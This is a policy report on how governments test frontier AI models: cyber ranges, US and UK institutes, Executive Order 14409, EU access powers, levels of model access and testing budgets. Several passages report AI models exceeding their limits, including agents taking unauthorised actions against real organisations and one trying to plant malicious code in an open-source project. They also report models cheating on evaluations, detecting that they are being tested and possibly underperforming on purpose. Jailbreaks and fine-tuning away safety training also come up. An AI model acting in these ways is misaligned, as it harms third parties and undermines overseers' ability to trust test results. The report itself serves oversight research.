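The range was easier than most real targets. The model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending, and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access, and that the test could not establish whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak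 evidence about its skill with that equipment.

The result also depended on the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview kept making progress up to that limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more tokens. An attacker able to use more tokens could therefore get a model to do more than it did in the government test.

UK AISI tracks progress across models by estimating the length of cyber task each can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

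The full extent of Mythos Preview's ability is hard to measure because UK AISI's test suite had become too easy. The suite contains only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the model completed all six every time. It did so under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which UK AISI keeps low so that it can compare new models with old ones. The institute is now building harder ranges with active defences.

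Harder tasks will not fix every measurement problem. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the flag by a route the designers did not intend can earn a score for a skill it does not have. In an earlier exercise, an AI agent on the institute's research platform identified the organisation running it, despite countermeasures. If a model can detect that a government is testing it, good behaviour during the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

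The tests can be dangerous too. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The testers had given the models internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). In 122 runs across seven models, the institute found 19 actions outside the limits of the test. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute later identified the model as Mythos 5 and tightened the security of its test environment.

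Any testing institute faces a trade-off, because the permissive conditions most likely to reveal what a model can do also allow it to do damage. Cutting the internet connection would reduce the risk, but officials would then learn less about attacks that require internet access.

### Feedback, release and retesting

The testers send their findings to the developer, which can repair a safeguard or change its plans. NIST says the aim of its agreements is information-sharing that leads to "voluntary product improvements". The developer can also repeat an old attack on each later model to check that the repair still works. OpenAI used these repeat tests, called regression tests, on GPT-6 Astra.

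The developer then decides whether to release the model, and with which safeguards. It usually explains its reasons in a system card, a document describing the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic concluded that the model had crossed its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher threshold for novel weapons. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

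In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports five cyber evaluations, two of them newly added, alongside cyber range tests by a government body, UK AISI. The company concluded that Opus 5 was more capable at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Mythos 5. It had improved at finding software flaws but was still far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. UK AISI's tests matter because a range tests a whole attack and because the developer did not run them. But they were one piece of evidence among several, and Anthropic weighed all of it itself.

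The developer largely decides how long testers get with a model. NIST's announcement of the May agreements mentions no minimum period, and the executive order of June 2026 sets a maximum of 30 days. A short period limits the slower methods most. Software can mark thousands of answers overnight, whereas researchers running an uplift study have to recruit people and watch them work.

The version tested matters as much as the time. After its first test of Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. The newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three, and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could partly be luck, but the first completion of "Cooling Tower" is harder to explain that way. An institute that tests an early version may therefore underestimate what the released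 model can do. If it waits for the final version, the developer has less time to act on the findings.

Testing continues after release. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other programs rely on. OpenAI's system card describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its makers intend. Both findings could be right, since a model can improve on most measures and get worse on one. Outside testers are useful partly because they choose different measures.

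### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering mandatory government reviews of new models, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mostly with defending computer networks. Section 3 covers frontier models. Instead of mandating reviews, it gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework.

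The classified test measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Officials also had to choose the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is not on that list, although it has a consulting role in the section as a whole. The section does not cover biology or chemistry, so testing in those fields is still arranged mainly through CAISI's own agreements.

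The framework lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The second item gives the government access for up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to trusted partners. Many summaries wrongly count the 30 days back from public release. Trusted partners are organisations that get a model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure who want to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to hospitals and banks on 1 June and to the public on 1 July. The government's access could then begin on 2 May, 60 days before the public release. The review is also supposed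 to happen before the developer gives the model to anyone else. The order has no rule for counting the days if a developer has no early partners and releases the model straight to the public.

During testing, the government must protect the developer's secrets with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and how officials may use the model. A collection of unreleased models and notes on their weaknesses would be a valuable target for foreign spies, a danger the Congressional Research Service also points out.

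Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This clause limits only what officials can do under the section. It does not stop Congress from passing a law or affect the government's other powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It also lists a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

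Observers disagree about whether the scheme is fully voluntary. Developers cannot opt out of being assessed, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, and officials share the assessments with them only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA decides which models are covered "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He accepts that handing over the model is optional. Under the order, the "covered" label by itself imposes no duty on a developer, so the objection mainly concerns its possible consequences. A customer or a future Congress might treat covered models differently, and the developer would have no obvious way to challenge the classification.

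The Congressional Research Service has the opposite worry, that the scheme may miss dangers because a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

The NSA is also an unusual tester because it wants to use the models. A presidential memorandum of 5 June instructed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. "We want access to all the models", the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Citing the New York Times, Defense One adds that the NSA was already experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA's hackers are well placed to judge a model's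 hacking skills, but they may want to keep and use a dangerous capability that CAISI or UK AISI would treat as a problem for the developer to fix.

### The framework of August 2026

The White House finished the framework by its deadline, according to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with selected companies. The officials had no plans to publish it, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026), and uninvited companies did not learn what was in it. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, and outsiders know about it from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

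Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports the framework's main terms, as described by its sources. A covered frontier model is a closed-source model (its developer keeps the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access in detail. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which should avoid the problem UK AISI had with its early copy of Mythos Preview but leaves less time to fix flaws.

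Some of this resembles what CAISI was already doing. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror existing evaluations. A company that already had an agreement with CAISI could therefore guess much of the procedure, but a newcomer would have to decide whether to join without seeing the rules.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights are published. One practical argument for this is that most of the leading ones come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to send an unreleased model to the NSA. But the exclusion also applies to American developers, and testing before release would be more useful for an open model than a closed one because the developer cannot recall it afterward. In July 2026 UK AISI found that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the leading closed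 models on cyber tasks, so a capability that the NSA finds in a closed model could be available for download within months.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from China, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Testers can still warn defenders after a model is released, but by then it is too late to change the model.

By September, companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models, or which models the framework covered, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source described the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for publicly reporting harm that a model causes before release, although an OpenAI agent had recently broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers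 share models. Testing before release is based on the assumption that a model is harmless until then, but a company's own agents can cause harm while it uses them internally.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Kosiba's remarks two weeks earlier did not make clear whether any company had submitted a model through it.

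At the end of September, six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, so it concerns how companies check themselves more than how the government tests their models. In November, PBS NewsHour published an Associated Press report, *AP sources* (2026), that CAISI staff were now informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about the institute's independence. A developer that shares an unreleased model under a CAISI agreement may therefore find it harder to know who in government will see the results.

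## How much access to the model each authority can obtain

What officials can learn about a model depends on how much access the developer gives them. With a customer account, they can see how the finished product answers. The weights, together with the developer's records, can help explain why it answers that way and what it could do if someone else controlled it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "black-box" access, which is close to what a customer has, as typical of third-party evaluations. Evaluators can query the model and read its outputs but cannot inspect anything inside it.

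The term "black-box access" comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) contrasted it with grey-box access, which gives the tester some of the model's internals, and white-box access, which gives the tester all of them. The paper also added "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents and data about how the developer built the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) later expanded these categories into a more detailed scale.

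### From a customer's account to the weights

Testers can find out how a released product behaves by using it as customers do, through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this access as the minimum for any informative audit, because the results show what the system would do in practice and the method works however the system is built. But customers get the model only after release and with every safeguard on. Developers also limit how many requests a customer can send, and Charnock and colleagues warn that these limits may leave testers with too few answers for a statistically significant result.

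A version with weaker safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got past its defences. Testers learn even more if they can switch off each safeguard separately. A product may refuse a request because the model was trained to refuse or because a separate filter, called a classifier, blocked the request, and a customer cannot tell which. If only the classifier kept users from getting a working recipe for a nerve agent, anyone who stole the model's weights could get the recipe, because the classifier is not part of the weights.

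This is still black-box testing, and its main weakness is that there are too many possible inputs to test. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about $10^{94}$ different 20-token prompts. Testers need only one prompt that produces a dangerous behaviour to show that it exists, but they cannot rule it out however many harmless answers they get.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide some or all of it from customers. The full reasoning, along with a log of an agent's actions, helps a tester work out why a model failed a task. It may have lacked the skill, refused, or done badly on purpose, and these can look the same from the answer alone. The reasoning is useful evidence but not a reliable account of how the model reached its answer. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models' explanations of their decisions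 tended not to match how the models had reached those decisions.

Some developers could also let testers see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer made up of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is the product of these:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a black-box tester needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate the 1-in-10,000 rate by running the model once on the prompt and answer. This works best for short answers, because a long answer can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability.

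Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, lets a tester find out what the model could do if someone modified it. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this can leave the harmful knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples. A tester who cannot fine-tune will see a hidden ability only if a prompt happens to bring it out. The risk is greatest for open-weight models and for models whose developers sell fine-tuning as a service, because users can fine-tune these models themselves.

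Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning counts as white-box or grey-box access. Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box, and reserve "white-box" for cases where testers can also change what the training rewards. An access agreement that promises "grey-box access" therefore may or may not include fine-tuning.

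Testers who have the weights and can see the model's internal activity can compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would change the output. They can use these gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, instead of guessing which ones to try. They can also alter the model's internal state directly and see whether a hidden behaviour appears.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between black-box and white-box access with a model that may be pandering to its users' political views. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. A white-box tester can also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and train a simple program to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program's predictions are no better than chance, the model probably isn't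 tracking the user's politics and so has little basis for pandering. This is stronger evidence than many conversations without signs of pandering, but it isn't proof, because a better program might find a pattern that this one missed.

Testers who cannot see inside a closed model can partly compensate by studying open-weight models. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones.

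Even the weights do not reveal how the developer made the model. If a model does very well on a set of biology questions, a tester needs to know whether the questions were in its training data. Testers also need the developer's internal test results, because a developer might report only how a model performed with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak. Some developers share a little of this information without handing over documents. OpenAI, for example, gave METR, an independent evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. METR could not verify the attestation, but OpenAI would have had to lie to conceal a contradiction, rather than just stay silent.

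The developer's staff can help an outside tester as much as its documents can. Fine-tuning a large model requires settings that the developer may have spent months refining, and a tester without them can waste the whole test period on a badly trained copy.

Testers need time to use any of these kinds of access. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most external evaluations. That minimum is almost as long as the 30-day maximum in Executive Order 14409.

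The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to define it. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk, grey-box access with substantial information for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for a step change. But someone has to judge the size of the jump before running the tests that would measure it. The developer is best placed to make that judgement and also has the most to gain from calling an update minor.

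### What a sandbox plan or an access agreement provides

The table compares a sandbox authority, a testing institute and the European Commission. It assumes that the sandbox participant has built its product on another company's closed model.

| Kind of access | Sandbox authority | Testing institute | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Yes | Yes, once the model is public; earlier if the developer agrees | Can order it |
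| Weaker safeguards | Only the participant's own safeguards | Often, by agreement | Can order it |
| Reasoning and logs | The participant's logs, and whatever the model's API returns | If the developer agrees | Can order it |
| Fine-tuning | Only if the developer sells it as a service | If the developer agrees | Can order it |
| Weights and internal activity | No | If the developer agrees | Can order it |
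| Internal documents and staff | The participant's | If the developer agrees | Can request documents and invite the developer to a dialogue |

A start-up whose tool ranks job applicants, for example, can agree in its sandbox plan to give the authority everything it controls, including its code, the standing instructions it gives the model, its test data, the record of past rankings and time with its engineers. But if the tool sends each application to a model that the start-up rents through an API, the start-up cannot share the model's weights or switch off the developer's filters. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give such customers documentation on what the model can and cannot do, but this is far less than access to the model itself. The authority could ask the developer for more, but the developer has not signed the sandbox plan and can refuse.

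Access to the model hardly matters in many sandbox trials. NAV could have given the Norwegian regulator full access to its model, but the hardest question in that trial was legal. The CNIL could advise France Travail without examining the internals of a language model.

The lack of access matters when the fault is in the model. If the hiring tool marks down applicants who took a few years off work, the authority can find this pattern by comparing rankings, and the start-up can add a correction. But neither can find out whether the bias comes from the model's training data, or whether it will reappear in a different form when the developer updates the model. A start-up that builds on an open-weight model can give the authority much more access, though usually not to the original training data.

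Testing institutes deal with the developer directly, so they can obtain more access than sandbox authorities, but only as much as the developer agrees to, which can change from one model to the next. UK AISI has tested weakened versions and early checkpoints of models, but even this counts as black-box access on Charnock and colleagues' scale.

UK AISI and CAISI could examine every parameter of China's Kimi K3 without asking anyone because its weights are open, but developers decide how much the institutes see of the more capable closed models.

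### The US request to test first

A developer's consent may also depend on its own government. In September 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to expand access. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed UK AISI, which tested OpenAI's Astra that same week. The UK's Cabinet Office replied only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

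On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to questions from either news organisation.

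The official's reason makes some sense. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before defenders have fixed those flaws, and each additional holder is another place from which it could leak. But the order of testing also affects who can test before release. If American officials take four weeks and the developer releases the model the day after they finish, UK AISI gets no time with it beforehand. The two countries' institutes avoided this problem in 2024 by agreeing to test models jointly.

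In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. UK AISI could have tested a launched model as a customer, but only with the safeguards in place, and its findings would have come too late to affect the release.

It is less clear whether the request explains Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing, prompting Anthropic to restrict the model. Other reports describe a request, and Anthropic has not confirmed the connection. The company had reason to take even a request seriously. Over the summer the US government had banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos, and in July Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House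 is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The White House soon reversed its decision, and the Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, had lobbied for the reversal and announced the next day that testing before release would continue. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as "very confident" of access to the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked him whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be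 "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Only 17 days passed between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, so the interruption was short and persuasion worked. But Britain was unusually well placed to persuade. Bloomberg calls UK AISI the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and a smaller country's institute would have less to offer in return. The institute could also miss a model entirely in 17 days, because its whole test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 took less than a week.

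### When the Commission can order access

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, without the developer's consent. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what it can demand. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), part of a guide to the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

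Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for any level of access to the model, including an API, the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It can also ask for the same access that the developer's employees have. Its decision requesting access must specify the technical means and the deadline, and can set a minimum speed, so a developer could not comply by providing a connection too slow to use. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, which gives a developer grounds to object if the Commission asks for the weights to answer a question it could answer through an API.

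The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the evaluators' prompts could train the next version to pass those tests without removing the underlying danger. Some test questions, such as those on biological weapons, are also hazardous themselves.

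Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to conduct such an evaluation in two situations, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The first is when the AI Office has asked a developer for information and has not received enough to judge its compliance with the Act. The second is when the AI Office is investigating systemic risks at EU level from one of the most capable models, particularly after the Act's scientific panel of independent experts has issued a formal alert. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

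These conditions suit an investigation better than a routine test. UK AISI tries to examine each important model before release, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The Commission needs a reason, either a gap in the developer's answers or a systemic risk to investigate. By the time it has consulted the Board and set a deadline, the model may have been in use for months.

It is uncertain whether the power covers models not yet on the market, but the text of the Act mostly suggests that it does not. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for those activities. However, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold for systemic risk, which can happen well before release. The new regulation also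 lets the Commission take urgent interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", if it finds preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. That phrase could equally mean blocking a first release or stopping further supply of a model already on the market.

On the most natural reading of the Act, the Commission may learn about a model before release but can order access only once the developer has put it on the EU market. That can happen before a full public release, because the Act counts any commercial supply in the EU, paid or free. Giving a model to a few European banks for early testing would probably be enough.

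When Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, the model was not on the EU market, so the Commission probably could not have ordered access to it. If a developer also sells a more restricted product in Europe built on the same underlying model, however, the Commission could examine the model through that product. Compulsory access therefore protects the EU when a developer wants European customers but refuses European evaluators, and much less when a developer or a government keeps a model out of Europe altogether.

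### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Frontier models are expensive to build and easy to copy, so a single leak of the weights could erase most of a company's advantage and give criminals the model. Partial access carries risks too. Charnock and colleagues note that testers can work out details of a model's size and design from the token probabilities alone. Testers could also deliberately use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, or accidentally leak a list of jailbreaks that still work. Those who visit several companies may unintentionally pass know-how between them. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff who are busy preparing a release.

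Another objection is that deep access is unnecessary. Google argued in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance "than direct access to source code", such as examining its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is more reasonable for source code than for weights, because the weights contain what a language model has learned, while the code that runs it is fairly short and reveals little of this.

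To address most of the security risks, researchers propose that the developer keep the weights on its own servers and offer a special API through which the tester can run almost any analysis but cannot copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) also treats it as a separate level, just below full access. In one version, the tester gets full access to a mock model, uses it to write the tests, and sends them to the developer to run on the real model.

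Such an API is hard to design because some harmless-looking outputs, such as the products of weights and activations, may be enough to reconstruct the parameters, even though a small portion of the weights themselves would reveal very little to a thief. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer should be able to challenge a particular request and have someone else decide. Under voluntary access agreements, the developer makes the final decision, so it can refuse any request it disputes. Under Article 92, the Commission both requests access and decides how much it needs, although a developer can challenge its decisions in the EU courts.

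Testers who need unrestricted access could work at the developer's offices, as inspectors in other fields already work on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites, whose operators have secrets at least as dangerous as an AI company's. Charnock and colleagues also propose accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms for sensitive documents, and rules that let each tester see only what their task requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean teams", people who can see confidential information but have no part in their organisation's competitive decisions.

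Casper and colleagues argue that with such measures an auditor need not pose more risk than an employee, and may pose less, because AI companies regularly hire researchers from their competitors. The comparison is fair for know-how but weaker for the weights, because a government's collection of models would attract more spies than any single employee. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told The Guardian in October 2026 that AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. If Irving is right, keeping testers out does little to protect the weights from the most capable thieves, but every extra copy gives those thieves another place to steal them from. This is a reason to test on the developer's servers rather than send the weights to a government.

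The European Commission's regulation includes some of these safeguards. Before it appoints outside experts, the Commission must check their information security and consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in at least the past 12 months. The experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the developer can raise concerns about their independence. Considering past contracts may narrow the choice of experts, because those with the most experience testing frontier models often gained it by working for the developers.

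If an evaluation leads to proceedings over a fine, the Commission must protect business secrets in its files. It can require the company to mark what is secret and explain why, and may treat anything left unmarked as open to disclosure. It can also release information over a company's objection if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure and gives at least a week's notice. The EU's draft sandbox rules place a similar burden on start-ups, which have fewer lawyers than frontier developers to handle it.

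The power to switch off logging conflicts with a standard protection, the audit trail. Charnock and colleagues recommend recording who connects to a server and what they do there, so that a company can trace a leak. With logging off, a developer whose weights leaked would have no record of whether an evaluator had copied them. A third party could keep the logs instead, sealed from the developer unless a leak occurred. The regulation neither requires this nor rules it out.

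## Staff, budgets and computing power

An authority's right to examine a model is of little use without staff to run the tests and money to pay for them. Spain has the most advanced AI sandbox in the EU, but its sandbox budget could not fund a programme of frontier model tests. When the Spanish government and the European Commission presented the pilot in June 2022, they expected it to cost about €4.3 million over roughly three years. UK AISI's annual budget is about fifty times the pilot's expected average annual cost.

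### What the testing institutes have

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, according to its own description of its work. In May 2024 it had just over 30 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, including the national AI Research Resource and a programme to build an exascale supercomputer, a machine that can do a billion billion calculations a second. It shares these facilities with other researchers, and the £1.5 billion is not part of its budget.

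Those machines help most with open-weight models, which the institute can download and run itself. A closed model normally runs on servers that the developer controls, so the institute needs the developer to supply the computing power for a test, free or for a fee.

The UK government's 2025 spending review pledged £240 million for the institute, Out-Law News reported. HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million in October 2026 in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The effect on the annual budget depends on how many years the money has to cover.

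CAISI's annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News. CAISI has also lost staff. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and as of November the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director. UK AISI has two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, according to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

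Despite its small budget, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. But it can call on experts from other agencies through its TRAINS Taskforce, including people who know how foreign states attack computer networks, while a national sandbox authority has few such experts to call on.

The EU's AI Office is larger than most sandbox teams are likely to be, but it has many other jobs. In 2025 the European Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. The office is the only EU body that can order access to a frontier model, but it expected to buy some of the skills it would need to use that access. That year the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million for technical help in assessing systemic risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

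### How far the EU's sandboxes have got

Ahern reviewed how all 27 member states were preparing their sandboxes as of June 2025 and sorted the countries into four groups. She used public information, mainly announcements by national authorities and commentary by practising lawyers.

| Stage in June 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Sandbox running | Spain |
| Setting one up | Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
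| Firm intention declared | Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
| No detailed public plans | 16 countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Sweden |

The groups add up to 26 countries, because Greece appears in none of them. The method also measures what governments had announced, which can differ from what they could do. For example, the last group includes France and Denmark, whose data protection authorities had already run sandboxes that dealt with AI, and Malta, which has had a "Technology Assurance Sandbox" since 2022.

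Experience with fintech sandboxes seems to have helped countries set up AI ones. Ahern found that every country with an AI sandbox or definite plans for one, except Croatia and Finland, had already run a fintech sandbox, compared with only half of the 16 others. She suggests that the earlier schemes gave officials some design experience to build on.

The European Parliamentary Research Service still relied on Ahern's count in 2026. It added that AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, had used its first trials to write guidelines on complying with the AI Act, and had published them in December 2025. The EU has since given member states an extra year, which relieves some of the time pressure, but governments still have to find the staff.

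Outsiders can't easily compare most sandbox budgets with UK AISI's, because governments tend to give the sandbox work to an existing body. Finland chose Traficom, its transport and communications agency, and Czechia chose its national standards agency. Lithuania split the task between an innovation agency and the communications regulator. Traficom's total headcount would mostly reflect staff who deal with vehicles, ships and radio frequencies rather than the sandbox.

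Spain's first call for sandbox applicants attracted 44 applications for high-risk systems, and the authority accepted 12. These included a tool that assesses people's credit risk, a system for transcribing emergency communications, an age-verification system and an early-warning system for incidents in crowds. To supervise them properly, officials need to know something about lending, emergency services, biometrics and public safety, and Spain brought its data protection and medicines agencies into the pilot. A dozen trials like these could fully occupy a small team even if none of them involved examining a frontier model.

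### Who a frontier evaluation needs

To test whether a new model could take over a company's network, a testing institute needs someone who understands real attacks to decide which steps to test, and engineers to build a simulated network. Other engineers write the software, often called a scaffold or harness, that lets the model issue commands and read the results. Security staff keep the model inside the simulation, and statisticians decide how many attempts are enough.

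After a test, people have to read transcripts, the step-by-step records of the model's attempts, to work out why it failed. UK AISI's automated tests of a single model can produce thousands of transcripts, many equivalent to dozens of pages of text. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a case study in which the institute analysed 6,390 transcripts and found problems such as refusals and faulty tool use. An evaluator who looked only at the scores could have mistaken some of these problems for a lack of ability.

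In July 2025 several experienced institutes tested AI agents together, mainly to study testing methods. AISI's account of the exercise cites an earlier finding that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". An authority new to testing could follow every instruction in a published test and still get a misleading result, for example because its test harness cut off long outputs.

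Sandbox authorities need a different mix of people. Ahern lists expertise in health and safety, ethics, law and fundamental rights, along with enough technical understanding to follow how a participant's system works. A sandbox whose staff lack this technical understanding may lose participants' trust. Following an engineer's explanation takes much less technical skill than designing a test that the engineer's company has not thought of.

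Lawyers and product-safety specialists cannot fill this gap. A product-safety specialist can judge whether an AI medical device works reliably in the conditions its maker intends, and whether the maker has documented the remaining risks. A lawyer can judge whether a hospital may use patients' records to train the device. Neither would normally know how to get a language model to produce the strongest attack it can, or how to tell whether an attack failed because the model is safe or because the attempt was weak.

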